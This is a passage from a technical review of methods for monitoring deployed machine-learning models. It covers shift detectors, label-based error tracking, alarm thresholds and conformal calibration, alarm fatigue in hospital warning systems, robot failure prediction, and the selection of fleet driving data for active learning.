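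The spreads of the other methods look much smaller, but they match the sampling error expected from 100 test batches and probably leave out differences between training runs. Two choices by Nguyen and colleagues also favoured D3M. They chose its settings partly for high detection, which requires examples of the harmful shift, and they counted only runs whose false alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%. Before deployment, an operator can discard runs with too many false alarms, but usually can't choose settings for high detection because they have no examples of the harmful shift.

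The proven guarantees for D3M apply to an idealised version that searches every model of a given type that fits the training data. They also require the rule linking inputs to correct answers to stay fixed. Even then, if the deployed model is poor, the alternative models may disagree with it more on familiar inputs than they ever could on live ones. The detection rate then stays about as low as the false alarm rate, however much data is available. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely.

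### A hospital stream that should raise no alarm

All three of those shifts were harmful, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every shifted batch would have scored perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days from about 900 features, such as laboratory results and diagnoses, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained the model on admissions up to mid-2017 and ran it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance barely fell, although the period includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Any alarm in those years would therefore have been false, and D3M raised few compared with the other methods. The paper gives the false-alarm rates only as a chart.

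For contrast, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Within the 14 days, 0.8% of the younger group and 7.8% of the older group died. Performance dropped clearly, and all the monitors detected the change when the share of older patients was large. D3M therefore distinguished the harmless shift from the harmful one here, but the two shifts also differed greatly in size. A harder test would pair a large harmless shift with a small harmful one.

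### Combining a shift signal with a drop in confidence

*When to Trust a PFN* tries to separate the two kinds of shift by requiring two signals at once. The paper concerns prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which developers pretrain on millions of synthetic tables. A PFN reads labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

The shift signal, called CALD, tests whether the network can change its original answers on an unlabelled live batch while still answering correctly on the anchors, a fixed set of labelled reference rows. The monitor trains the last part of the network for 50 steps to do both. If the batch resembles the anchors, these goals conflict, and the error on the anchors stays high. If the batch differs from the anchors, the network can change its answers on the batch without disturbing those on the anchors, and the anchor error falls. The monitor runs the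 same procedure beforehand on batches known to be familiar, and reports a shift when the live batch's final anchor error is lower than in all but 5% of those runs. It restores the original network after each run.

The formula for lost accuracy shows why this signal responds to any change in the inputs, including harmless ones. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if confidence has also dropped by more than a set amount. The paper defines reference confidence as the probability of the correct label rather than the chosen answer.

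The paper proves that this drop tracks the lost accuracy under several assumptions:

- On reference data, both the average probability of the correct label and the average confidence match the accuracy.
- The live data are a mixture of ordinary reference cases and cases very far from them.
- The model gives all the far cases practically the same prediction, because it finds nothing in them to tell them apart.
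- Its confidence in that prediction matches how often the prediction is right.

Suppose 30% of a live batch is far from the reference data, and the model's accuracy and average confidence are both 0.88 on the rest. The model assigns all the far cases to one common class with a confidence of 0.55, and half of them belong to that class. Average confidence across the batch then falls by 0.3 × (0.88 − 0.55) ≈ 0.10, and accuracy falls by 0.3 × (0.88 − 0.50) ≈ 0.11. If the model had assigned the far cases to that class with a confidence of 0.88, accuracy would have fallen by the same amount with no drop in average confidence.

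The last assumption is the weakest, because no one can check it without labels from the live data. The third is an idealisation. The paper supports it with a theorem about networks with a single attention layer, but actual PFNs have many. The paper also treats the first assumption as a property of any well-calibrated model, but a model that chooses between two classes with a confidence of 0.88 every time, and is right 88% of the time, gives the correct label an average probability of only 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79. Its measured drop in confidence would be −0.09 with no shift at all, and its confidence would have to fall by 0.09 before the measure reached zero. Using average confidence on both sides of the comparison, as in the estimate above, avoids this problem.

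The paper tested the combination with one PFN on 15 datasets, counting a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. The averages for the confidence drop alone come from its results for each dataset.

| Signal required for an alarm | Silent on harmless shifts (7 datasets) | Alarm on harmful shifts (8 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift signal | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Confidence drop | 0.76 | 0.97 |
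| Both | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Requiring a fall in confidence as well as a detected shift removed many false alarms and only slightly reduced detection. On data about hospital readmissions for diabetes, where accuracy had risen, the monitor went from always raising an alarm to never raising one. On a bank's marketing data, the requirement didn't help because confidence fell there too. Accuracy on that data dropped by 4.4 points, just under the cut-off for a harmful shift, and many operators would have wanted to know about a drop that large.

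But the confidence drop alone did better than the paper's emphasis on the pair suggests. It detected 97% of the harmful batches, 20 percentage points more than the combination, though it stayed silent on harmless batches 7 points less often. On the heart disease data, it raised an alarm on 98% of the harmful batches, while the shift signal did so on only 29%. The combination requires both signals, so it can't detect more harmful batches than the weaker one does. The shift signal has one advantage, a proven limit on its false alarm rate on unchanged data, whether or not the model is calibrated. An operator mainly worried about missing failures would still do better with the confidence drop, at least on data like these, where the models' confidence mostly fell when their accuracy did.

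### Tracking actual errors with delayed labels

Some failures occur without any change in the inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* simulated these by keeping the inputs of ten datasets and reassigning the correct labels, as might happen when a bank changes its definition of default. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the ten datasets, CALD did no better than with unchanged data. It did better on the tenth only because the sampling had slightly altered the inputs. No other label-free monitor could have done better, because a model that receives the same inputs produces the same outputs, confidence and disagreement as before.

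In many applications, labels eventually arrive for at least some cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use them to test directly whether the error rate has risen by more than the operator will tolerate. The method needs no assumption about the kind of shift.

1. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and an acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.
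2. From a labelled reference set, the method computes an upper bound on the reference error rate, which allows for the limited size of that set.
3. Each time labels arrive for live cases, it updates a lower bound on the live error rate.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the live rate exceeds the upper bound on the reference rate plus the tolerance.

The bounds have to remain valid however often the operator checks them. An ordinary 90% confidence bound is wrong 10% of the time if the operator checks it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Recomputing it after every new label creates many more chances for error. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Their own bounds are slightly wider at any given moment, but they keep the chance of a false alarm below the chosen level for as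 long as the monitor runs.

For the model in the worked example, the reference error rate is 0.12. With 1,000 labelled reference cases, the upper bound might be about 0.145, and a tolerance of 0.05 puts the alarm level at 0.195. On the second stream, where confidence did not change, the live error rate is 0.40. With a simple bound for a single check (Hoeffding's inequality, at the 97.5% level), it would take about 44 labels to show that this rate is above 0.195. On the first stream, the error rate is 0.24, and the same calculation gives about 900 labels. A bound that allows for continual checking needs more labels, and one that adapts to the variability of the errors needs fewer, but with either bound a moderate failure still takes many more labels to detect than a severe one.

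In their experiments, the test mostly raised no alarm for changes that looked bad but did little damage. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested for a 10-point rise in errors on digits that were blurred, covered with zigzag lines or moved to one side. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although a person would hardly notice the change. On photographs with three levels of artificial fog, they tracked how often a set of candidate labels included the right one, and only the thickest fog consistently raised an alarm.

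The test also works when the data drift gradually, but it then tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to a late rise in errors. If the example model ran normally for 10,000 labelled cases and its error rate then jumped to 0.40, the running average would need about 3,700 more cases just to reach 0.195. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, since false alarms will eventually happen and the operator can control only the average time between them.

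### What a small random labelled sample adds

Besides the delay, a problem with waiting for labels is that the cases whose labels arrive may be unrepresentative. For example, a lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan. Labels for flagged cases are skewed as well. In the earlier example of a monitor that checks 1,000 frames, 47% of the flagged frames were failures, compared with 10% of all frames, so an operator who labelled only the flagged frames would estimate the detector's failure rate at almost five times its true value.

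A random sample of live cases avoids this, and it doesn't have to be large. If an operator gets labels for 100 random cases from the second stream and the model is right on 60, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.50 to 0.70, which rules out the 0.88 that average confidence suggested. A random sample would work equally well if the inputs had stayed the same and only the correct answers had changed.

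The same labels show whether the operator can trust the label-free signals on the new data. In the first stream, 100 labels would put the gap between confidence and accuracy near 0.02, give or take 0.08, and the operator could keep using the estimate with some assurance. In the second, they would put the gap near 0.30. The operator could then subtract this new gap for as long as the stream lasts and re-estimate it every week from a few random labels. Because such a sample is too small to reveal a loss of two or three points, it works best alongside the label-free monitors. An alarm from one of them is a good reason to label another few hundred random cases at once rather than wait for the next weekly batch.

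## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the alarm

Whether an alarm watches single inputs or a whole stream, someone has to choose its threshold. A low threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms, and the AUROC can't settle the choice. A realistic test of an alarm has four steps:

1. Decide which event the alarm should predict, and how early a warning has to come to be useful.
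2. Split the data by time or site, so that the threshold comes from one period or place and the test from another. A random split can put nearly identical cases on both sides.
3. Ask the people who will respond how many alarms they can handle, and set the threshold on the first part of the data to match.
4. Leave the threshold alone and measure the detection rate, precision, warning time, and alarms per hour or episode on the second part.

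Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, tested a hospital alarm in a similar way. Every 30 minutes, their model estimates the risk that a patient in a children's intensive care unit will critically deteriorate. They defined deterioration as any of four emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned breathing tube, and counted a warning only if it came 1 to 24 hours ahead. They chose a threshold that had caught 80% of events in records from 2021 and 2022, then ran the model for 90 days in 2026 without showing staff the alerts.

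The model caught 73% of 99 events, compared with 39% for the hospital's existing rule-based tool and 23% for the staff's twice-daily risk meetings. The median warning time was about 15 hours. The model raised an average of 0.21 alerts per patient per day, but an event followed only 4% of them.

Tweedy and colleagues chose their threshold by detection rate. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a paper on intensive-care warnings, argues that staff should agree on a limit on alerts before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores the patients in 20 beds six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If they will tolerate only two, the alert rate can't exceed 1.7%.

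### When failures are rare

Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 inputs a day and fails on 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If the monitor detects 80% of these failures, it raises 4,000 true alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate for the other 995,000 inputs.

| | 5% false positive rate | 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms a day | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| False alarms a day | 49,750 | 4,975 |
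| Precision | 7.4% | 44.6% |
| All alarms per hour | 2,240 | 374 |

In general, with a failure rate π, a detection rate d and a false positive rate f:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, precision depends mostly on the ratio of πd to f, so f has to be about as small as the failure rate for half the alarms to be real. The second column also assumes detection stays at 80%, but raising the threshold usually lowers detection. If it fell to 50%, precision would be 33%.

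### What counts as one case

A false alarm rate is hard to interpret without its unit. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports false alarm rates for one alarm of 5.3% per short interval and 10.0% per window of several intervals, neither of which is a rate per hour of driving.

The difference can be much larger. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested hospital software that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. When they used one score per hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one, when they judged the scores hour by hour against what happened in the next eight hours.

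For patients who developed sepsis, the per-stay method takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so it ignores any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so they had fewer chances to trigger a false alert.

Tests on robots can have a similar flaw when failed runs last longer than successful ones. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms whose failed runs all lasted until the time limit, while successful runs ended sooner, so a score that only counted steps separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000). When they compared runs over the same early period, the AUROC of one monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

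### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a proven limit on false alarms. For a robot, engineers collect n successful runs that they did not use to train the monitor, and record the highest score in each. To allow false alarms on at most a share α of successful runs, they sort these n values from lowest to highest and use the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th value.

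The proof requires the new successful run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that all orderings of the 100 runs are equally likely. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% probability. D3M similarly sets its threshold at a quantile of disagreement on familiar batches.

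The guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs. A monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it and catch about 5% of failures. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration runs, the actual rate for any one threshold typically differs from 5% by about 2 percentage points.

A calibration set can be too small to give a threshold. With five runs and α = 10%, the formula sets the threshold at the sixth of five values, which doesn't exist. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) had only five calibration runs for each test on recordings of real robots, so it reported no false alarm rate for those tests.

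Scores often change as a task proceeds, so some monitors use a threshold that varies over the run. *SAFE* (2025) and Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, do this while still limiting false alarms over the whole run. According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), calibrating each time step separately makes a monitor more sensitive but raises more false alarms. The paper's monitor requires two signals to agree, one based on the robot's observations and one on its actions, and it caught 91% of failures. An alarm on either signal alone caught every failure but was very often false.

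### Why the guarantee can fail

Successive cases often depend on one another, so even a thousand frames from one sunny drive are a poor guide to scores in the rain. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that robot data are usually correlated over time, and that worn hardware or drifting sensors also change the data.

Weak dependence between cases causes only a limited loss of coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) derives a small bound on this loss. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites a result in which the loss grows with √(t/n), so quadrupling the calibration data would halve it. Here t measures how long the dependence lasts and n is the number of calibration cases.

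A shift in the data can do far more damage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) uses conformal prediction to produce lists of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. Lee calibrated the method on supply-chain data from early in the COVID-19 pandemic and tested it on later data. On three of eight tasks, the lists included the right answer only 12% to 22% of the time, while on another the rate stayed at 99.9%. Standard shift tests detected a change on all eight tasks, so they could not identify the ones where the 90% guarantee had failed.

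An alarm threshold may not keep false alarms at the target rate when the tasks are new. In tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, a monitor with a 5% target raised false alarms on 26.5% of successful runs on new tasks.

An operator who learns how each run ended can keep adjusting the threshold. Jadhav and colleagues aim for false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Their method raises the threshold by 0.045 after a successful run with an alarm and lowers it by 0.005 after one without. These changes cancel out when 10% of successful runs have an alarm. In simulation, the overall false alarm rate was 8% to 9%, but it reached 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. Many runs failed under those conditions, so the method had fewer successful runs to use in correcting the threshold.

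The method has to ignore failed runs when it adjusts the threshold. When the threshold also moved after failures, correct alarms pushed it up, and the share of failures caught in one set of tests fell from 94% to 29%. Adjusting the threshold also doesn't help if the score no longer ranks failures above successes. A fixed monitor had an AUROC of only 0.536, where 0.5 is chance, on recordings of real robots that had switched to another task.

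### Frequent alarms from an accurate monitor

A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many alarms, as Mahato and Ren (2026) found in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on five simulated tasks with 100 runs per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%.

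Mahato and Ren trained a linear classifier on OpenVLA's internal activity to recognise the steps just before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.972 within failed runs with the rectangle. A simpler signal, how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance. When they shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the classifier, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

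The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs (those with unaltered images), and an alarm required two consecutive steps above it. The monitor still raised an average of 3.32 alarms per clean run. Because the threshold allows a 5% rate per step rather than per run, a run of 400 steps would have about 20 steps above it. Calibrating on the highest score in each run avoids this problem, but the higher threshold may miss more failures. Some of the alarms may also have been correct, because OpenVLA failed on 43 of the 100 clean runs even without a monitor.

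The study's main limitation is that it fitted and evaluated the classifier on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The 0.972 therefore comes from near-repeats of the training runs and doesn't show that the classifier can predict failures in new ones. The study also counted alarms on the same clean runs it used to set the threshold. Mahato and Ren recommend a test with new starting positions and seeds, separate clean data for the threshold, and failure times checked by a person.

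Engineers can also make an alarm look better than it is by adjusting its rules after seeing the results. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) guards against this by setting the rules before fitting the alarm. The rules allow false alarms on 5% of the successful runs used for fitting and require three consecutive frames above the threshold to trigger the alarm.

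### Warning time

An early study of warning time, *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022), simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, guided by a camera. Its vision model had been trained on morning images. As evening fell, the aircraft consistently failed to stay on the runway after about 6:20 pm.

| Detector | Average time of alarm | Compared with failure |
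|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 5:12 pm | 68 minutes before |
| Conformal detector using learned features | 5:30 pm | 50 minutes before |
| Conformal detector using raw images | 7:25 pm | 65 minutes after |

Recency prediction trains a small network to predict which of two images is newer. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time. The detector keeps a running value that starts at 1, and multiplies it by about 1.46 after a correct prediction and 0.54 after a wrong one. It raises an alarm when the value reaches 100, which takes thirteen correct predictions in a row from the start. Without a shift, the chance of the value ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. The method uses only one image from each taxiing run because images from the same run are too closely related to count as separate evidence.

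Without any shift, recency prediction raised false alarms in 2 of 300 trials. All three detectors had the same 1% limit on false alarms, so the limit didn't show which would warn in time. The 68 minutes also depend on how quickly it gets dark. An operator who stopped all flights at 5:12 pm would lose an hour of safe operation. Luo and colleagues intend the alarm to prompt maintenance or retraining, not to stop an aircraft.

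Average warning times can mislead because they leave out missed failures. *ReAP* (2026) measures the time from the alarm to the start of the failure as a share of the run's length, and averages it over detected failures only. In its tests, one monitor had a longer average warning time but caught relatively few failures.

The share of all events with enough warning is more informative than the detection rate and median warning time alone. One alarm in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* detected 33.1% of 308 events, with a median warning of one second, but gave at least one second's warning for only 19.8% of all the events.

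How early an alarm must come depends on the response to it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed runs from many saved points to see when the robot could still succeed. For one robot model, only 14 of 66 failed runs had any point from which continuing would probably work. A scripted recovery, in which the arm paused and pulled back before trying again, raised this to 33. The last such point was typically around step 64 of 220, but one simple monitor raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

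### Alarm fatigue

Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *From Sentiment to Signal* cites reviews in which intensive-care nurses describe alarms as excessive. The reviews also link excessive alarms to a loss of trust in monitoring. A silent trial can't measure this effect because staff don't see the alerts. Tweedy and colleagues found a 73% detection rate, which is the share of events that staff could have been warned about, but staff might have ignored some of those alerts.

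Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for a while after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the AUROC of the sepsis software fell from 0.62 to 0.53 because early false alerts silenced later ones that might have been useful. Tweedy and colleagues used a 12-hour pause and still caught most events, probably in part because they accepted warnings up to 24 hours before an event, so a second alert could still count. The sepsis test accepted warnings only up to eight hours before. Tests of an alarm should include the pause, since it can change how well the alarm works.

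Running several alarms at once increases the number of alerts staff receive. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated separate alarms for nine symptoms, each set to go off before 10% of treatments. At least one went off before 35.7% of treatments. Dividing a 10% total equally among the symptoms gave each an alarm rate of 1.11%. Using the same 41% risk threshold for every symptom gave the same total but no alarms for nausea or anxiety, so the choice between these two methods determines which symptoms staff are alerted to.

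### Separate thresholds for stopping, saving and retraining

Some alarms have more than one threshold. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* uses an amber threshold of 50 and a red threshold of 80, and sets the red one high to limit unnecessary alerts. An operator can similarly set separate thresholds on one score for stopping the system, saving a case and considering retraining.

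The threshold for stopping depends on how much a false alarm wastes compared with how much a correct one saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made this comparison for a robot that abandons its run and starts again after an alarm. They assumed that one reset is equivalent to ten typical successful runs. Based on their figures for one monitor, catching a failure saved robot time equivalent to about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24. The monitor therefore had to catch about 14 failures to make up for one false alarm.

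The monitor would have broken even at a false alarm rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%, so never stopping would have been better. Every failure in these tests was a run that took too long. If a failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable. The response to an alarm also matters. Using the scripted recovery instead of a full reset cut the monitors' overhead by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not make any of them clearly worthwhile on the two main sets of tests.

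In the rare-failure example, a precision of 7.4% would be too low for a person answering alarms but high enough for choosing which cases to save, because failures would still be about 15 times as common among the saved cases as in a random sample.

An operator can use day-to-day changes in the number of alarms to decide when to retrain, but a low threshold is a poor choice for this. If the failure rate in the example doubled to 1% and nothing else changed, the monitor with the lower threshold and a 5% false positive rate would raise 57,500 alarms a day instead of 53,750. This 7% increase could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between weekdays and weekends. At the higher threshold, with a 0.5% false positive rate, alarms would rise by 44%, from 8,975 to 12,950. The operator could therefore save cases at the lower threshold and count alarms at the higher one.

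## Choosing which flagged cases to collect and label

A low threshold for saving cases fills storage quickly. In the earlier example of a million inputs a day, the monitor with a 5% false positive rate flagged 53,750, far more than most labelling teams could handle. The operator usually has to cut the number on the device to save bandwidth, and again on the server to save labellers' time.

### What a vehicle saves

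A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 216,000 frames in two hours of driving. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that routine situations dominate passively recorded logs because these logs reflect how often events occur. A vehicle therefore needs a capture trigger, a rule that determines which recordings it keeps and sends.

Some triggers are driving events. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from Data* lists three that can start a transmission: the emergency braking assistant activates, the driver brakes fully, or the driver swerves suddenly. The car then sends data such as camera images, its sensors' detection results, speed and steering angle. It doesn't transmit continuously, and customers have to consent first.

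A disagreement in which the driver brakes hard and the software does not is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can reveal a pedestrian the detector missed without any drop in confidence. But people also brake hard for reasons unrelated to the model, and a missed person on the far pavement causes no braking.

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent that Tesla filed in 2019, describes triggers for specific objects and scenes. Engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand images of a tyre in the road, for example. They train a small classifier to recognise it from the internal activity of the network that the car already runs, then send the classifier to the fleet wirelessly. The classifier adds little computation and leaves the driving software unchanged. The car keeps an image if the classifier's score passes a threshold and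 any extra conditions are met, such as the driver having recently switched off automated driving.

The conditions can also limit uploads. One example in the patent allows at most one capture every 30 minutes, and only after the car has been driving for 20 minutes. On a two-hour drive, that trigger would produce at most four captures from the 216,000 frames.

A trigger like this collects more examples of what the engineers already know they need. It will not find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, and a classifier trained on so few examples will miss some tyres. Karpathy's patent partly addresses the misses. If enough cars send images from one place, the server can request images from other cars nearby even when the classifier's score is low, which might add a view of a half-hidden tyre. The patent describes a design but doesn't establish that any car uses it.

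The same caution applies to *Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data*, a patent by Niu and Gaikaiwari assigned to the robotaxi company GM Cruise. In their system, the fleet's computers send the cars triggers and upload priorities. If the priority is high enough, the car stops driving so that it can process the data before sending it.

An operator can also run a larger model, one too slow to use in a car, on uploaded recordings in a data centre and flag the frames where its outputs differ from the car's. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a related arrangement, in which "Critic" teacher models assess driving behaviour and help train student models, which then search driving logs for interesting or problematic scenes. Waymo (2026) reports using its critic to detect undesirable driving in simulation and on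 the road. A larger model can make the same mistakes as a smaller one, especially if both were trained on the same data, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the car's output was correct.

Many methods for choosing data would not run on a car. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) points out that they assume central computing and ample resources. Selecting varied images, for instance, requires comparing each one with those from the rest of the fleet. Thresholds and time limits are easier to apply on the car, and finer selection can wait until the data reach a server.

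### The old model gathers data for its successor

Capture triggers run on the model already in the cars, but the images they save will train its replacement. *Back to the Future* (Frickenstein, Thoma and colleagues, 2024), a study from BMW and two universities, calculated that the largest network it tested would need about 395 milliseconds per image on an older onboard computer, compared with 10 on a newer one. Cars already on the road may therefore be unable to run the future network to select its training images.

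They simulated the handover with public datasets. Over ten rounds, one network scored a pool of images and picked those with the highest entropy, until it had selected a fifth of the pool. They then trained another network on the selected images. The table shows results on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset where the task is to assign a class to every pixel. The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, averaged over classes.

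| Network trained on the selection | Images picked by MobileNetV3 | Picked by Xception-65 | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 60.1% | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 64.2% | 61.8% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 57.2% | 56.6% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 73.8% | 71.2% |
| Xception-65 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 72.4% |

MobileNetV3, a small network, was the best or second-best at picking cases for all five networks. Xception-65 was the largest network compared and had the highest accuracy when trained on the full dataset, but it was the worst or second-worst at picking cases for four of the five, including itself.

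Across three datasets, selections made by a different network beat random choice in 25 of 28 pairings. Random choice won the other three, which were half of the six pairings on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. The overall success rate is therefore less reassuring for an operator whose incoming data is varied.

Frickenstein and colleagues suggest that small networks select images well because their entropy values spread more widely, which separates important images from unimportant ones. But the selection rule uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by the same positive factor wouldn't change the selection. A wider spread can help only if the order is also more reliable.

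*Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification* (Lu, Li and Lin, 2023) compared 17 selection rules on datasets with two classes. Choosing the most uncertain examples worked less well when a linear classifier chose them for a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. When the model choosing the examples matched the model being trained, it was the best rule on most of the datasets, though often by a small margin. On heart disease data, the rule's average accuracy over the whole labelling budget was 81.6%, compared with 80.5% for random choice and 89.3% for a near-optimal order computed using the test answers. More than half of the rules had no significant advantage over random choice.

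The networks in the BMW study had the same final layers and were all pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain why their selections transferred so well. An operator replacing a convolutional network with a transformer can be less sure that selections will transfer. Rescoring the stored images with the new model before paying for labels would help, although it can't recover images that the old triggers didn't flag.

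### Selecting by uncertainty, by diversity, or by both

Active learning uses the model's own signals to choose which unlabelled cases people should label. The simplest rule picks the N cases with the highest uncertainty. With video, this can waste much of the labelling budget. If one frame of a cyclist in heavy rain scores high, the next fifty probably will too, and annotators would then draw almost the same box on every frame.

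Diversity rules instead choose images that differ from one another. They represent each image by its features and measure the distance d from each candidate to the nearest image already chosen. Core-set selection repeatedly takes the candidate with the largest d. The k-means++ rule picks at random, favoring candidates with larger d. Neither rule accounts for the model's performance, so both can select unusual images for labeling even when the model already handles them well.

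Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe a production system at the chip company NVIDIA that can combine the two approaches. It multiplies each distance by an uncertainty score s:

core-set: choose the x with the largest s(x) · d(x)

k-means++: P(x) = s(x) · d(x) / Σ s · d

Suppose the selection already includes one frame of a cyclist, and three candidates remain.

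| Candidate | Uncertainty s | Distance d | s · d | Probability under k-means++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next frame of the same cyclist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Another cyclist on another road | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Empty car park | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 24% |

The software would select the near-duplicate if it ranked cases by uncertainty alone, or the car park if it used only distance. Using the weighted core-set rule, it selects the second cyclist, as it usually would using k-means++. It then recalculates the distances before selecting the next case.

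In tests where each selection rule added 10,000 images to 100,000 labelled ones, random choice gave the detector a score of 69.7. Scores are mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure for detectors, weighted over object sizes. Choosing by uncertainty alone gave 70.4. Ten variants that also encouraged diversity gave between 70.2 and 71.3, and eight of them beat uncertainty alone. The paper reports no variation between runs for this comparison, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

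An object detector also needs a way to combine an image's many scores into one. NVIDIA's system calculates uncertainty at every position in an image, for example as the mutual information among the ensemble's members. Ranking images by their maximum score lets a single odd position determine an image's rank, while ranking by the average can put an image with many slightly uncertain objects ahead of one with a single cyclist that the detector is very unsure about.

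The rule for selecting images affects the cost of labelling. In a test with batches of 200,000 images, selecting by maximum mutual information gave an accuracy of 75.3 and required labelling 4.8 million boxes. Selecting by the total entropy of all predicted boxes raised accuracy to 75.7, but it favoured crowded scenes and required 7.1 million boxes. An operator who pays annotators by the box would pay almost 50% more for a gain of 0.4 points.

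Part of the benefit came from changing the mix of training images. Haussmann and colleagues ran three rounds of selection, adding 200,000 images each time. In one version, the software could choose images that already had labels, so the training set contained extra copies of the difficult ones. After three rounds, this version scored 73.2 with 402,000 different images, while training once on each of the 850,000 available images scored 69.0. For bicycles alone, the scores were 65.3 and 55.6. An operator may therefore get some of the improvement by repeating difficult images that are already labelled, before buying new labels.

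### NVIDIA's night-time test

The same paper compared active learning with human experts on a problem similar to the pedestrian example. NVIDIA's detector had been trained on 850,000 images, few of which showed people or bicycles at night. The team used recording metadata to narrow its unlabelled data to 2 million night images. An ensemble of eight models scored these, and the software took the 19,000 highest-scoring images, alternating between people and bicycles. Experts chose another 19,000 by hand. The team then trained a detector with each set added to the original training data. It repeated the comparison three times, each time keeping a different tenth of the new images for testing.

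The table shows the percentage improvement over the original detector.

| | Experts' images, tested on both selections | Active learning, tested on both | Experts' images, tested on expert-chosen images | Active learning, tested on expert-chosen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | +1.36 | +5.94 | +2.28 | +3.18 |
| People | +0.74 | +3.28 | +1.28 | +1.35 |
| Cars | +0.62 | +1.07 | +0.58 | +0.28 |

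On the combined test images, active learning improved bicycle detection more than four times as much as the experts' choices did. But the ensemble that chose the training images had also chosen half of these test images. A detector trained on images for which the ensemble's predictions were uncertain should do especially well on similar test images. When the team tested only on images the experts had chosen, the advantage for bicycles shrank to a factor of 1.4 and the advantage for people almost disappeared.

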